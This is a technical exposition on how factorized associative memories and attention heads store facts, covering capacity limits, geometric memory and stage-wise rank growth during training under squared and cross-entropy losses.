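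The circle works because the memory can choose where to put each item. In a transformer, an attention head usually receives vectors that the rest of the network also uses, so it can't arrange them to suit its own facts. Nichani and colleagues model this with fixed random unit vectors with $n$ entries. They prove that if no two inputs share an answer, some matrix of rank $d$ recalls all $N$ pairs with high probability once $nd$ exceeds $N$ by a power of $\log N$. Their construction is

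$$W = \Big(\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i v_i^\top ,$$

where the $v_i$ are random Gaussian vectors. The first factor is the usual sum of outer products, and the second limits the rank to $d$.

To see why this works, make the $v_i$ the columns of $Q$. The memory then compresses each input vector $e_x$ to the $d$ numbers $Q^\top e_x$, and the score of $y$ for $x$ is

$$\sum_{x'} \big(u_y\cdot u_{f(x')}\big)\,\big(Q^\top e_{x'}\cdot Q^\top e_x\big).$$

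For the right answer, the term with $x' = x$ is about $d$. Most other terms are the product of an overlap of about $1/\sqrt n$ between two output vectors and an overlap of about $\sqrt d$ between two compressed inputs. Their signs are random, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{Nd/n}$. The signal is therefore larger than the interference by a factor of about $\sqrt{nd/N}$. With $n = 1000$ and a head of width and rank 64, this factor is 8 for 1,000 pairs and 2.5 for 10,000 pairs. The logarithmic factors in the theorem ensure that the signal exceeds the score of every wrong answer, not just a typical one.

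Nichani and colleagues also show that no memory can do much better for its size. Storing $N$ random associations among $M$ possible answers without error takes at least $N\log_2 M$ bits, not counting the fixed vectors. The circle is also subject to this kind of limit. Its two factors contain $4N$ numbers, which need more precision as the margins shrink.

A memory with random $v_i$ has a capacity roughly proportional to $d$. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the best memory of a given rank loses much less capacity as the rank falls. They measure the load as $N\ln N/n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the vectors. The largest load that permits perfect recall tends to 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter, so a quarter of the rank keeps about 60% of the capacity. Near capacity, the singular values of the best low-rank memory follow the same pattern as the largest singular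 values of the best full-rank one. The low-rank memory's capacity is proportional to the sum of the squares of its singular values, and small singular values contribute little to that sum.

The proof of these limits covers a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing answers. When inputs share the same answers, the proof shows that a memory of each rank can reach the same loads, but it doesn't rule out higher ones. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves the upper limit for shared answers at full rank. The result depends on the definition of recall, because perfect recall becomes impossible for large $n$ if $N$ grows in proportion to $n^2$, without the logarithm.

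### Whether training finds compact memories

Gradient descent may not find a compact memory even when a theorem proves that one exists. For example, when a memory of inner width 2 learns the 100-item identity target from small random weights, all the modes are equally strong, so the random initial weights determine which two directions it learns. The items are then scattered in the plane like random points, and the memory recalls an item only if no other item extends further in its direction. On average it recalls about six of the 100. Its squared loss is 49, the same as for the circle, which recalls all 100, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the circle.

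A somewhat greater width solves the problem without careful arrangement. With an inner width of 30, a random start almost always leads to a memory that recalls all 100 items, with a loss of 35. A width of a few times $\ln N$ is generally enough, because random vectors with that many entries are unlikely to overlap strongly.

Nichani and colleagues point out that gradient descent can also reach the construction for fixed vectors in a single step on $P$, if $Q$ stays at its random values and the loss only rewards high scores for the right answers. Only $P$ is trained, and the product has rank $d$ after the first step, so the rank does not grow incrementally.

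Giorlandino and colleagues trained both factors using the cross-entropy loss and Adam, a common optimizer with a separate step size for each weight. At full, half and quarter rank, accuracy stayed at 100% up to a sharp transition, which came at somewhat higher loads than the theory predicts. They attribute this difference to the modest size of the memories. The singular values also agreed closely with the theory. These results are good evidence that training can use a narrow memory well, although no theorem guarantees it. They don't show that training a wide memory would produce a low-rank solution, because the width imposed the rank in these experiments.

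Gradient descent is slower when facts appear with unequal frequencies, but Kim and colleagues show that over many steps, gradient descent on a single matrix still approaches the limit of about $n^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors. Their multi-step result uses a simplified update in place of the exact gradient.

### Facts stored in the arrangement of embeddings

A network with trainable embeddings can store facts in the embeddings' positions, as in the circle. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026, first released in 2025). They contrast it with a lookup table that links arbitrary, nearly perpendicular vectors.

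The main task uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model learns every edge as a pair of neighbouring nodes. It is also trained to find the path from the centre to a given end node, but only for some end nodes. The first step is the hardest because it requires knowing which path the end node is on. If the model stored the edges in a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back through up to ten edges in a single prediction, which should be extremely hard to learn without feedback on the steps in between.

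Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers, and a sequence model without attention called Mamba, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Even when path-finding practice covered only the first step and 75% of the paths, accuracy on the remaining paths was as high as 100%. The embeddings suggest that the models could find the right path by comparing vectors, since the vector for an end node was closer to the vector for the first node on its own path than to the vectors for the first nodes on other paths. When the researchers froze the embeddings, models failed to learn this kind of multi-step composition.

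The same arrangement appeared when the models learned only the edges and never practised finding paths, so the path-finding task can't be the cause. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also reject three other explanations:

- A shortage of capacity doesn't explain it, because on small graphs the same models could fit the edges with frozen embeddings and one trained layer. The arrangement also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common methods of discouraging memorization.
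- Ease of learning favours the lookup table. On a tiny graph, wide models could form one in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100.
- Compactness doesn't favour either solution by much. For graphs with about as many edges as nodes, a lookup table needs at most about twice as many bits as a geometric memory.

To isolate the effect, they trained a two-layer model whose scores are the inner products of the embeddings. When the nodes formed a single closed loop, the model learned an essentially two-dimensional arrangement, even though its embeddings had 100 dimensions, more than the graph had nodes. The arrangement is again a circle, because the broadest patterns that distinguish nodes in a loop are the cosine and sine of their position. The task is to name a neighbour, but a circular arrangement gives each node itself the highest score and its two neighbours the next highest,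 so another part of the network would have to suppress the node's own score. Deeper models showed a weaker preference for using only a few dimensions.

Incremental rank growth doesn't fully explain this result, because under the squared loss a wide memory would eventually learn the weaker directions too. In these experiments, the weaker directions faded during training, leaving only a few directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give a partial proof of how this can happen under the cross-entropy loss. They leave open why it happens in general, why a geometric memory prevails over a lookup table in deeper networks, and which properties of the data and the optimizer determine the mixture of the two.

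The clearest evidence that embeddings can store facts comes from an experiment in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026). Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about $N$ subjects, with $R$ kinds of fact for each. They then froze the MLP, which processes each position separately, and gave the subjects new embeddings built for a new set of facts. The frozen MLP retrieved the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select an answer from an embedding. The researchers also prove that an embedding dimension proportional to $R\log N$ is enough, and in their experiments the width required for training grew in the same way. Both papers rely mainly on synthetic data, so they don't show how much of a large language model's knowledge is stored this way.

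### Accuracy and rank during training

Accuracy can reach 100% before the loss visibly falls. In an example with 100 equally common facts, one-hot vectors, an inner width of 400 and an initialization scale of $\alpha = 0.001$, the scores start out random, so about one answer in 100 is right. As $\mathbf p_k$ and $\mathbf q_k$ align, each item's vector comes to match its answer's vector. By time 1, every right answer scores about 0.0015, while wrong answers typically score within 0.0001 of zero, so the memory recalls all 100 facts. The loss has fallen by only 0.3% at that point, and the main drop in loss comes around time 4.3. The stable rank is about 25 at time 1 and rises to 100 as the weaker directions catch up, without any change in accuracy.

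The required margin can greatly change the accuracy curve, even when the singular values are the same. In the four-country example, Oslo and Copenhagen tie for Norway when only the two strongest modes are present. From an aligned start with $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, however, the small contribution from the unfinished modes puts Oslo ahead by 0.003 at time 8. If any lead counts as correct, the answer was already correct before the first mode appeared. If a lead of 0.1 is required, the answer is still wrong at time 8 and becomes correct only as the last two modes rise around time 13.

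Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly when the memory has not just gained a mode, and it can stay constant while the rank changes. Testing for incremental rank growth requires measuring the singular values of the product during training.

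## What changes under cross-entropy loss

Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, but the exact solutions above mostly rely on the squared loss. The start of training changes little under cross-entropy. A factorized memory with small initial weights still grows first along a single singular direction, but of a different matrix. Later stages change more because scores can grow without bound and there may be no saddle where training stalls.

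### The direction out of the origin

Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the training data, $p(y,x)$ the frequency of the pair, and $V$ the number of possible answers. With one-hot inputs, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{x,y} p(y,x)\,\ln \pi(y|x),$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the softmax gives to $y$. Gradient flow has the same form as before, with a new matrix in place of the residual:

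$$\frac{dP}{dt} = GQ, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = G^\top P, \qquad G_{yx} = p(y,x) - p(x)\,\pi(y|x).$$

While both factors are tiny, all scores are close to zero and the softmax gives every answer the probability $1/V$. The matrix that drives early growth is therefore

$$G_0 = p(y,x) - \frac{p(x)}{V},$$

which is the input-output correlation matrix with the average of each column subtracted. The early alignment argument applies to $G_0$ unchanged, so its strongest singular direction grows fastest. The theorem of Li and colleagues about the first round of greedy low-rank learning also covers this step if one direction is strictly the strongest.

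Take two inputs with one answer each and frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3. Then

$$G_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & -0.15 \\ -0.35 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & -0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank one and a singular value of $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{0.35^2+0.15^2} \approx 0.54$. Its single direction raises the first answer over the second for the first input and does the reverse for the second input, so the memory learns both facts in one stage. Under the squared loss, the same data have two modes, with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the memory learns the facts in two stages.

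Every column of $G$ sums to zero, so a memory with $V$ answers has at most $V-1$ modes to learn. For three facts with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squared loss gives three growth rates equal to those frequencies, while cross-entropy gives two, 0.44 and 0.25. The faster mode separates the most common fact from the other two. Alone, it gives the right answer the highest score for the two more common inputs, but for the rarest input the second fact's answer scores highest. In the earlier example of four countries and their capitals, centring removes the strongest mode, because that mode gave every capital the same score and the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores.

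Expanded to second order around zero scores, cross-entropy is approximately a squared loss whose target score is $V\,p(y|x) - 1$, with the errors for input $x$ weighted by $p(x)/V$. For a fact with a single right answer, the target for that answer is $V-1$, but the expansion is accurate only while scores are well below 1. It therefore describes the long, invisible growth at the start of a stage but fails before the mode is fully learned.

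### A saddle needs finite scores

Under the squared loss, the plateau after $k$ modes lies at the best rank-$k$ memory, whose scores are all finite. Under cross-entropy, there may be no best rank-$k$ memory, because making the scores larger can always lower the loss further. In that case, training has no saddle to approach at that rank.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) derives the best scores for word vectors trained with a full softmax when the rank is unrestricted. The best score of a word in a context is the logarithm of its probability there, plus a constant that can differ between contexts. These scores are finite only if every word has a nonzero probability in every context. When that holds, the loss rises without limit as the differences between scores grow, so a best memory exists at every rank.

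Suppose text about each of the four countries names its own capital 60% of the time, its neighbour's 30% and each distant capital 5%. If the countries are equally common, $G_0$ has singular values of 0.2, 0.075 and 0.075. The loss starts at $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The regional mode lowers it to 1.018, where the model gives 45% to each capital in the right region and 5% to each of the others. This point is a true saddle with finite scores. The two modes that separate neighbours then lower the loss to its minimum of 0.967. As they grow, the strength of the regional mode falls slightly, from 4.39 to 4.28. Under the squared loss with equally common inputs, a finished mode keeps the same strength as later modes grow.

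Suppose that the distant capitals never occur, so that the probabilities are two thirds, one third and zero. Strengthening the regional mode alone then always lowers the loss, which approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ without reaching it, and there is no longer a finite saddle. The loss curve still looks like a staircase, so a flat stretch does not prove that training is near a saddle. From an aligned start at $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, the regional mode appears near time 28 and the other two near time 80. The loss stays within 0.02 of 0.693 from about time 50 until the second drop begins.

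In this example, the regional mode grows without limit, while the modes that separate neighbours settle at a finite strength. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) finds the same division in general. Among words that follow a context, the differences between scores converge to the logarithms of their probability ratios, here $\ln 2$ for Oslo over Copenhagen. The component that separates these words from those that never follow the context grows without limit, and it depends only on which words occur, not on how often. The result describes solutions with a penalty on the weights, in the limit as that penalty goes to zero. Zhao and colleagues use this limit as a stand-in for long training, so the result doesn't describe how the weights change along the way.

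Facts with exactly one right answer each are the extreme case. At a stationary point $G^\top P = 0$, which for every input $x$ means

$$P_{f(x)} = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,P_y ,$$

where $P_y$ is the row of $P$ for answer $y$ and $f(x)$ is the right answer. Each answer's vector must equal a weighted average of all the answers' vectors, with every weight positive. The answer that extends furthest in some direction can't be such an average unless all the others extend equally far. If every answer is right for some input, all the vectors must then be identical, and the model must give every answer the same probability. So a memory of one-to-one facts has no finite saddles at all beyond the initial state of uniform guessing.

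This removes an assumption that the usual proofs rely on. *InRank* (2023) explains that proving growth one rank at a time requires showing, for every rank, that a gradient-flow path leads from one stationary point to the next. The greedy algorithm also trains until it reaches a stationary point before it adds a column. With one-to-one facts under cross-entropy, it would never reach one, so its first round would never end.

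A rank-2 memory that places its items on a circle already separates every item, so multiplying its scores by a growing constant sends the loss to zero without a third mode. Whether gradient flow adds one anyway depends on how the modes interact during training.

### How the softmax couples the modes

Under the squared loss, each mode had its own equation. The softmax prevents this because the probability of one answer depends on the scores of all of them. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, found an initialization that makes the equations manageable. It requires $K$ equally common answers, with $K$ a power of two, and takes its singular directions from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of $+1$ and $-1$ entries with perpendicular rows. Every column of scores then contains the same numbers in a different order. The softmax preserves this pattern, so the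 singular directions stay fixed and only their strengths change.

With four answers there are three modes. In suitably rescaled units, let their strengths be $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The right answer leads the three wrong ones by $2(a_1+a_2)$, $2(a_1+a_3)$ and $2(a_2+a_3)$. If $q_{12}$, $q_{13}$ and $q_{23}$ are the probabilities of those wrong answers, then

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = 2a_1\,(q_{12}+q_{13}),$$

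and the other two equations have the same form. A mode grows only while the model still gives some probability to the wrong answers that this mode helps to rule out.

If the three modes start at $10^{-3}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, every wrong answer at first has probability 1/4 and all three modes grow at a relative rate of 1. The strongest mode appears near time 7. It rules out two wrong answers but leaves one tied with the right answer, so the loss flattens near $\ln 2$. Because of this tie, the other two modes keep growing at exactly the same rate, and the next one appears near time 14. The right answer is then more probable than any other, and the four items sit at the corners of a square, which is the circle arrangement for four items.

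The third mode has reached only about 0.001 at this point, and its growth rate collapses along with the wrong answers' probabilities. When the loss has fallen to about 0.0001, around time 1,200, the mode still has less than 1% of the strength of the other two. For it to catch up, the right answers would have to lead by thousands, and the time required grows exponentially with the lead. The loss therefore drops only twice, although there are three modes. Under the squared loss, the missing mode would have added as much to the loss as each of the others and would have grown at the expected time.

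The missing mode does appear in the limit of infinite time. Garrod and colleagues prove that, from any start of this kind with positive strengths, the ratios between the strengths converge to one. In this final arrangement, called neural collapse, all classes are equally far apart. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance to this arrangement, falls throughout training. The approach can still be slow. In one of their runs, which had eight answers and began with four strong modes and three weak ones, the strengths became less equal for most of the run, as training stayed near a low-rank arrangement.

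Ordinary starts mostly avoid this delay. For small random weights and very large inner width, Garrod and colleagues prove that the modes emerge from the early phase with nearly equal strengths. The memory then learns all the facts together, in a single drop of the loss, as it does under the squared loss when the facts are equally common. In simulations with four answers, small random starts behaved much like the Hadamard start.

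*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies deeper products. It is not the 2019 work on toy models that has the same main title. With two factors, unequal modes drift towards each other while the scores are small, but with three or more, the larger modes grow relatively faster and the gaps widen. Depth also changes which arrangement is best in the long run. If $N$ balanced matrices each have norm 1 and $r$ equal singular values, their product has norm $r^{-(N-1)/2}$, so a lower rank gives larger scores for the same size of weights. For ten answers, neural collapse has rank 9 and the circle has rank 2. Neural collapse gives the right answers a larger lead with up to four matrices, and the circle does with five or more.

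*The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that other low-rank arrangements become better solutions than neural collapse sooner, with three matrices and at least six answers, or with four or more matrices and at least four answers. In the limit of infinite depth, the best solution places the answers evenly on a circle, at least among symmetric arrangements with vectors of equal length. In experiments with image classifiers, adding layers to the final part of the network lowered the rank of its scores, while widening them generally raised it.

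These are the strongest proofs for cross-entropy with several answers, but both papers assume equally common classes. All singular values of $G_0$ are then equal, so the proofs can't show that a memory learns stronger modes first. For data with unequal singular values, the evidence for the order of the later stages under cross-entropy comes from experiments.

### Experiments with next-word prediction

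The most direct experiments come from Zhao and Thrampoulidis, whose toy sentences about organisms appeared earlier. They start from a free-embedding model, which gives each distinct context its own trainable vector instead of using a network to compute that vector from the context's words. This model is a factorized memory with a one-hot input for each context and an inner width at least as large as the vocabulary.

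Their target is the centred support matrix. Its uncentred version has a 1 wherever a word ever follows a context and a 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the average of each column gives

$$\widetilde S_{zj} = \begin{cases} 1 - n_j/V & \text{if word } z \text{ follows context } j,\\ -\,n_j/V & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of different words that follow context $j$. The choice comes from the end of cross-entropy training, since $\widetilde S$ approximates the component of the scores that grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues prove this approximation only for symmetric cases and otherwise support it with experiments.

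Zhao and Thrampoulidis then fit $\widetilde S$ with the squared loss, which lets them apply the theorem of Gidel and colleagues to the new target. Under this theorem, mode $k$ appears at the rescaled time $T_k = 1/\sigma_k$ when training starts from a vanishingly small aligned initialization. Zhao and Thrampoulidis acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy, because of the coupling between singular directions, and offer the squared loss as an approximation near zero.

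The approximation is better the more closely $\widetilde S$ resembles $G_0$, the matrix that drives the first stage. The two are proportional if all contexts are equally common and each has the same number of equally likely next words. They differ completely in the example where distant capitals have a probability of 5%. Every capital can follow every country there, so $\widetilde S$ is zero, yet the memory learns in two clear stages. If the distant capitals never occur, $\widetilde S$ contains the regional mode but not the modes that distinguish Oslo from Copenhagen. $\widetilde S$ is more informative for real text, where most contexts have few possible next words, but it still does not depend on frequencies.

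Zhao and Thrampoulidis tracked the singular values of the score matrix during training with cross-entropy. The larger ones started growing earlier and stayed ahead, which supports the predicted order. All of them continued to grow instead of levelling off, so there is no clear point at which a mode is complete.

They also trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on the sentences about organisms and recorded which groups of words it confused at epochs 0, 20, 40 and 200. It had learned broad categories such as animals and plants by epoch 20, and learned finer ones, such as living in water or reproducing with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200.

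Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a three-layer convolutional network, two common classes of 100 images and two rare classes of 10. Each image has one label, so $\widetilde S$ is proportional to $G_0$ if every image counts as a separate input. Its singular values are about 10 for the contrast between the common classes, 7.4 for common against rare, and 3.2 for the contrast between the rare classes. The confusions disappeared in a matching order:

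| Training step | What the network did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Assigned every image to one common class |
| 13 | Told the common classes apart but misclassified the rare ones |
| 30 | Began to recognize the rare classes |
| 55 | Confused only the rare classes with each other |

The network classified every image correctly by step 60. It learned common classes before rare ones, as the theory predicts, but a single unfactorized matrix would also learn them in that order. Neither the digit experiment nor the transformer experiment measured singular values, so they show the order of learning but not whether the rank grew in steps.

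A control experiment with squared loss in the free-embedding model tests the mechanism more directly. Zhao and Thrampoulidis reduced the weight on the contexts of common classes so that all the singular values were equal, and the modes then appeared at the same time.

Stages under cross-entropy can also have a cause other than rank. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) studies how the vectors of input tokens change during training from small weights. The vectors first reflect how often each token occurs with each answer, regardless of the rest of the sequence. Later they reflect combinations of the token with one other token, then with more. Gradient terms for larger combinations contain more embedding factors, so small initial weights suppress them more strongly. In a model trained to add numbers, the vectors first lined up by the size of the numbers and later separated odd numbers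 from even.

Yao and colleagues define their stages by how many tokens a statistic involves. One such stage could add several modes or none, so a staircase in a language model's embeddings doesn't establish incremental rank growth. In models with attention, the size of each gradient term also depends on the attention weights, which also change during training.

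## Stages in an attention layer, where two memories are multiplied

An attention head contains two associative memories, each usually a product of two trained matrices. The key-query memory determines how much weight each earlier token gets, and the output-value memory determines what each token contributes. The head multiplies the weight by the contribution, so a token affects the prediction only if both are nonzero. Stages can therefore arise from the factorization within either memory, from the multiplication of the two, or from the way several heads divide a task.

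The multiplication is easiest to follow in linear attention, a simplification that leaves out the softmax and uses the key-query scores directly as weights. After the head has read the token at position $t$, its score for answer $y$ is

$$\sum_{s\le t}\big(x_s^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,x_t\big)\big(u_y^\top W_OW_V\,x_s\big).$$

This expression contains four trained matrices. If they all start at scale $\alpha$, the head needs a time of order $1/\alpha^2$ to leave the origin, like any product of four matrices. With a softmax, tiny key-query scores give every position the same weight, not a weight near zero. The head therefore starts by averaging the tokens, and its output-value product can grow exponentially from the first step. The key-query product can only grow later, because changing the weights of tokens has no effect while those tokens contribute nothing.

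### Recalling a fact from a sequence

Nichani and colleagues, whose capacity theorem for narrow memories appeared earlier, also followed a linear attention head through training. Each training sequence contains a subject, such as France, and a relation, such as "capital", at random positions among noise tokens. After a final end token, the model must output the answer, Paris. No answer belongs to more than one relation.

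The embeddings are fixed and orthogonal, the loss is cross-entropy, and each of the two memories is a single trained matrix. Because the query always comes from the end token, only one entry of the key-query matrix matters for each token $z$, written $w_z$. The output-value entry that links token $z$ to answer $a$ is $o_{a,z}$. The score of $a$ is the sum of $w_z\,o_{a,z}$ over the tokens in the sequence.

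Adding scores is enough to find the right answer. For example, "France" can raise the scores of Paris and the French president, while "capital" can raise the scores of all capitals, so only Paris gets both contributions.

Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{do_{a,z}}{dt} = w_z\,g_{a,z}, \qquad \frac{dw_z}{dt} = \sum_a o_{a,z}\,g_{a,z},$$

where $g_{a,z}$ measures how much the model underestimates answer $a$ in sequences that contain $z$. These are the equations of a factorized memory, even though neither matrix is itself a product. They also have a conservation law of their own: for every token, $w_z^2 - \sum_a o_{a,z}^2$ stays constant.

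Nichani and colleagues set every $o_{a,z}$ to $\alpha$ at the start and choose the $w_z$ so that this constant equals $\alpha^2$. No $w_z$ can then fall below $\alpha$, which keeps training away from the saddle where both factors vanish. The gradient can approach zero only if the errors $g_{a,z}$ do. When they do, the model gives almost no probability to answers that never go with the subject or never go with the relation, which leaves only the right answer. The paper uses this argument to prove that the loss converges to zero.

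### The relation comes before the subject

While the weights are tiny, the model gives all $A$ answers the same probability, so $g_{a,z} = p(z)\,(p(a|z) - 1/A)$, where $p(z)$ is the fraction of sequences that contain $z$. For a fixed token this is a single column of numbers, so each token has exactly one mode. Its growth rate is the length of that column,

$$\sigma_z = p(z)\,\sqrt{\sum_a \big(p(a|z) - 1/A\big)^2}.$$

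A token grows quickly if it is common and narrows down the answer. Noise tokens give no information about the answer, so their growth rate is zero.

In one experiment, Nichani and colleagues used 16 subjects and four relations, each with eight possible answers. The loss started near $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then stalled near $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ before falling to zero. During the plateau, the model had learned which answers fit each relation but ignored the subject. If asked for the capital of France, such a model would name a random capital. Nichani and colleagues call this phase hallucination because the answer is plausible but wrong. A head with softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar phase.

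The order follows from the formula for $\sigma_z$. If every answer to a relation fits the same number of subjects, each relation grows at a rate of about 0.077 and each subject at about 0.029. Each relation is four times as common as each subject, but a subject narrows the 32 answers down to four and a relation only to eight, which partly offsets the difference in frequency.

Nichani and colleagues prove the separation for small $\alpha$ when all subject-relation pairs are equally common. If there are enough subjects and noise tokens, the weights of both stay below $\sqrt\alpha$ until the model's predictions are close to the best ones possible from the relation alone. With $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and at most $D$ answers per relation, the theorem requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$. This is 128 subjects for the experiment, which showed the plateau with 16. The requirement is higher than the experiment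 needed because the proof bounds a subject's growth rate by $2/S$, or 0.125 here, which is more than four times the actual rate. They also warn that the intermediate phase may look different when subjects do not greatly outnumber relations.

### How long the two phases last

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, calculated how long the separation lasts in a version of the task where every subject-relation pair has its own answer. They found that, under gradient flow, the time to learn the subjects divided by the time to learn the relations scales as $\sqrt{S/R}$, up to logarithmic factors.

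The growth rates already contain this ratio. A given subject occurs in a fraction $1/S$ of the sequences and leaves $R$ equally likely answers. A column with $R$ entries of $1/R$ has length $1/\sqrt R$, so for large $S$ and $R$,

$$\sigma_{\text{subject}} \approx \frac{1}{S\sqrt R}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{relation}} \approx \frac{1}{R\sqrt S}.$$

For $S = 64$ and $R = 16$, each relation appears four times as often as each subject but leaves four times as many possible answers, which makes its column half as long as a subject's. The relation therefore has a net advantage of a factor of two. The ratio of learning times in the simulation by Li, Di and colleagues was also about 2.

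To follow training beyond the early phase, they start all subjects with the same weights, all relations with the same weights, and every token's outputs already pointing towards its own answers. Gradient flow preserves this symmetry. The probability of the right answer is then a product of two parts,

$$\frac{1}{1+(S-1)e^{-\ell_S}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+(R-1)e^{-\ell_R}},$$

where $\ell_S$ is the score that the right subject adds to its own answers, compared with other answers, and $\ell_R$ is the same for the relation. The two parts evolve independently.

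Suppose that $w_z$ and the length of each token's output column both start at 0.01. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, solving the equations shows that the relation part reaches 50% accuracy near time 840 and the subject part near time 1,590. Around time 840, $\ell_S$ is only about 0.02, so the model can hardly tell the 64 subjects apart.

The last few per cent take longest to learn because the gradient shrinks as the right answer's probability approaches one. Reducing the error of either part to $\delta$ takes time roughly proportional to $1/\delta$. Both parts slow down in the same way, so the ratio of about $\sqrt{S/R}$ persists at high accuracy. Spectral and sign-based updates on the same task can change this ratio.

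### Whether this counts as rank growth

Only the column for the end token matters in the key-query matrix, so the learned part of that matrix has rank one throughout training. The output-value matrix gains rank in stages, but many directions appear at once.

Li, Di and colleagues derive the gradient of this matrix from their symmetric start, which gives the rank of each stage. The relation part has one column per relation. These columns sum to zero because adding the same score to every answer doesn't change the softmax, so the relation part has rank $R-1$. The subject part has rank $S-1$, and within each part all singular values are equal. With 16 relations and 64 subjects, the matrix gains 15 directions in the first stage and 63 in the second. In the example above, the stable rank of what the matrix has learned is close to 15 during the plateau and reaches about 42 when the subject part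 is 90% accurate.

A target with a block of equal modes produces this pattern, and the modes are equal here because the data is uniform. If some relations were more common than others, their growth rates would differ and the first stage would spread out. The stages don't depend on a factorized output-value matrix, since multiplying by $w_z$ is enough to produce them. Splitting that matrix into two small trained factors would give each token's contribution three factors, and the plateaus would lengthen like $1/\alpha$ instead of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Neither paper analyses that case.

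### One coordinate at a time

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* that rank grows one step at a time in a transformer with any number of layers and heads. They make the strong assumption that the key, query, value and output matrices are all diagonal and that training changes only these matrices.

The product of two diagonal matrices is diagonal, and its entries are products of two numbers. Collect the diagonals of all key and value matrices in a vector $u$ and those of the matching query and output matrices in a vector $v$. The network then depends on its attention weights only through the products $u_iv_i$, and gradient flow gives

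$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i\,g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the pull on coordinate $i$, the rate at which the loss falls as $u_iv_i$ increases. Each $u_i^2 - v_i^2$ stays constant, which is balancedness for a single coordinate. The sum $u_i + v_i$ changes at the rate $g_i(u_i+v_i)$, so it grows or shrinks exponentially while the pull is constant, as it nearly is during a plateau.

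To track the small coordinates, write their sums as $u_i + v_i \approx \alpha^{b_i}$. Every exponent $b_i$ starts at 1. A positive pull lowers it, and at $b_i = 0$ both factors have reached ordinary size with the same sign. A negative pull raises it. Since $(u_i+v_i)(u_i-v_i)$ stays of order $\alpha^2$, a sum of order $\alpha^2$ means that the difference has reached ordinary size. At $b_i = 2$ the coordinate is therefore active with a negative product. In units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the time until coordinate $i$ becomes active is

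$$\Delta_i = \begin{cases} b_i/g_i & \text{if } g_i > 0,\\ (2-b_i)/|g_i| & \text{if } g_i < 0,\end{cases}$$

and infinite if $g_i = 0$. The coordinate with the smallest $\Delta_i$ ends the plateau. The active coordinates then settle at a new stationary point within a time that doesn't grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. The pulls take new values there, and the inactive coordinates continue from the exponents they have reached.

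If the pulls on inactive coordinates never changed, this rule would give the earlier result that mode $k$ appears near time $\ln(1/\alpha)/\sigma_k$. In a nonlinear network, the pulls can change at every stage, which can change the order in which coordinates become active. In the following example, coordinate A becomes active at time 0.5 and changes the pulls on B and C. Those pulls then stay fixed.

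| Coordinate | Pull before 0.5 | Exponent at 0.5 | Pull after 0.5 | Active at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

B starts with a stronger pull than C, but its pull changes sign when it has covered half the distance. B then moves back past its starting point, and C overtakes it. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the first coordinate becomes active near time 3.5, C near 6.9 and B near 13.8.

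According to the theorem, as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the weights between two stages converge to the stationary point that this procedure predicts, and each stage adds at most one active coordinate. In the transformer, each stage increases the rank of either the key-query product or the output-value product by at most one, in at most one head of one layer. A coordinate can also become inactive again.

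Each head must therefore learn its output-value product first. While that product is zero, the head adds nothing to the network's output, so the gradient for all its key-query entries is zero.

### What the diagonal theorem leaves out

Some of the assumptions concern the path of training. No two coordinates may become active at the same time, each stationary point must be a strict local minimum with respect to the coordinates active there, and small disturbances must not change where a stage ends. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the last two conditions on a single diagonal head that learned to imitate another. After small perturbations, the weights returned to the stationary point or continued along nearly the same path. Stages were already visible at $\alpha = 0.01$.

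The condition on local minima excludes losses with exponential-like tails, because under such losses the weights may grow forever instead of settling. The cross-entropy loss is smooth enough for the theorem but has such a tail. An ordinary factorized memory had the same problem with one-to-one facts. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that regularization, a penalty on large weights, might fix this. The best scores could also stay finite if every answer sometimes occurs in every context, although the other assumptions would still need checking.

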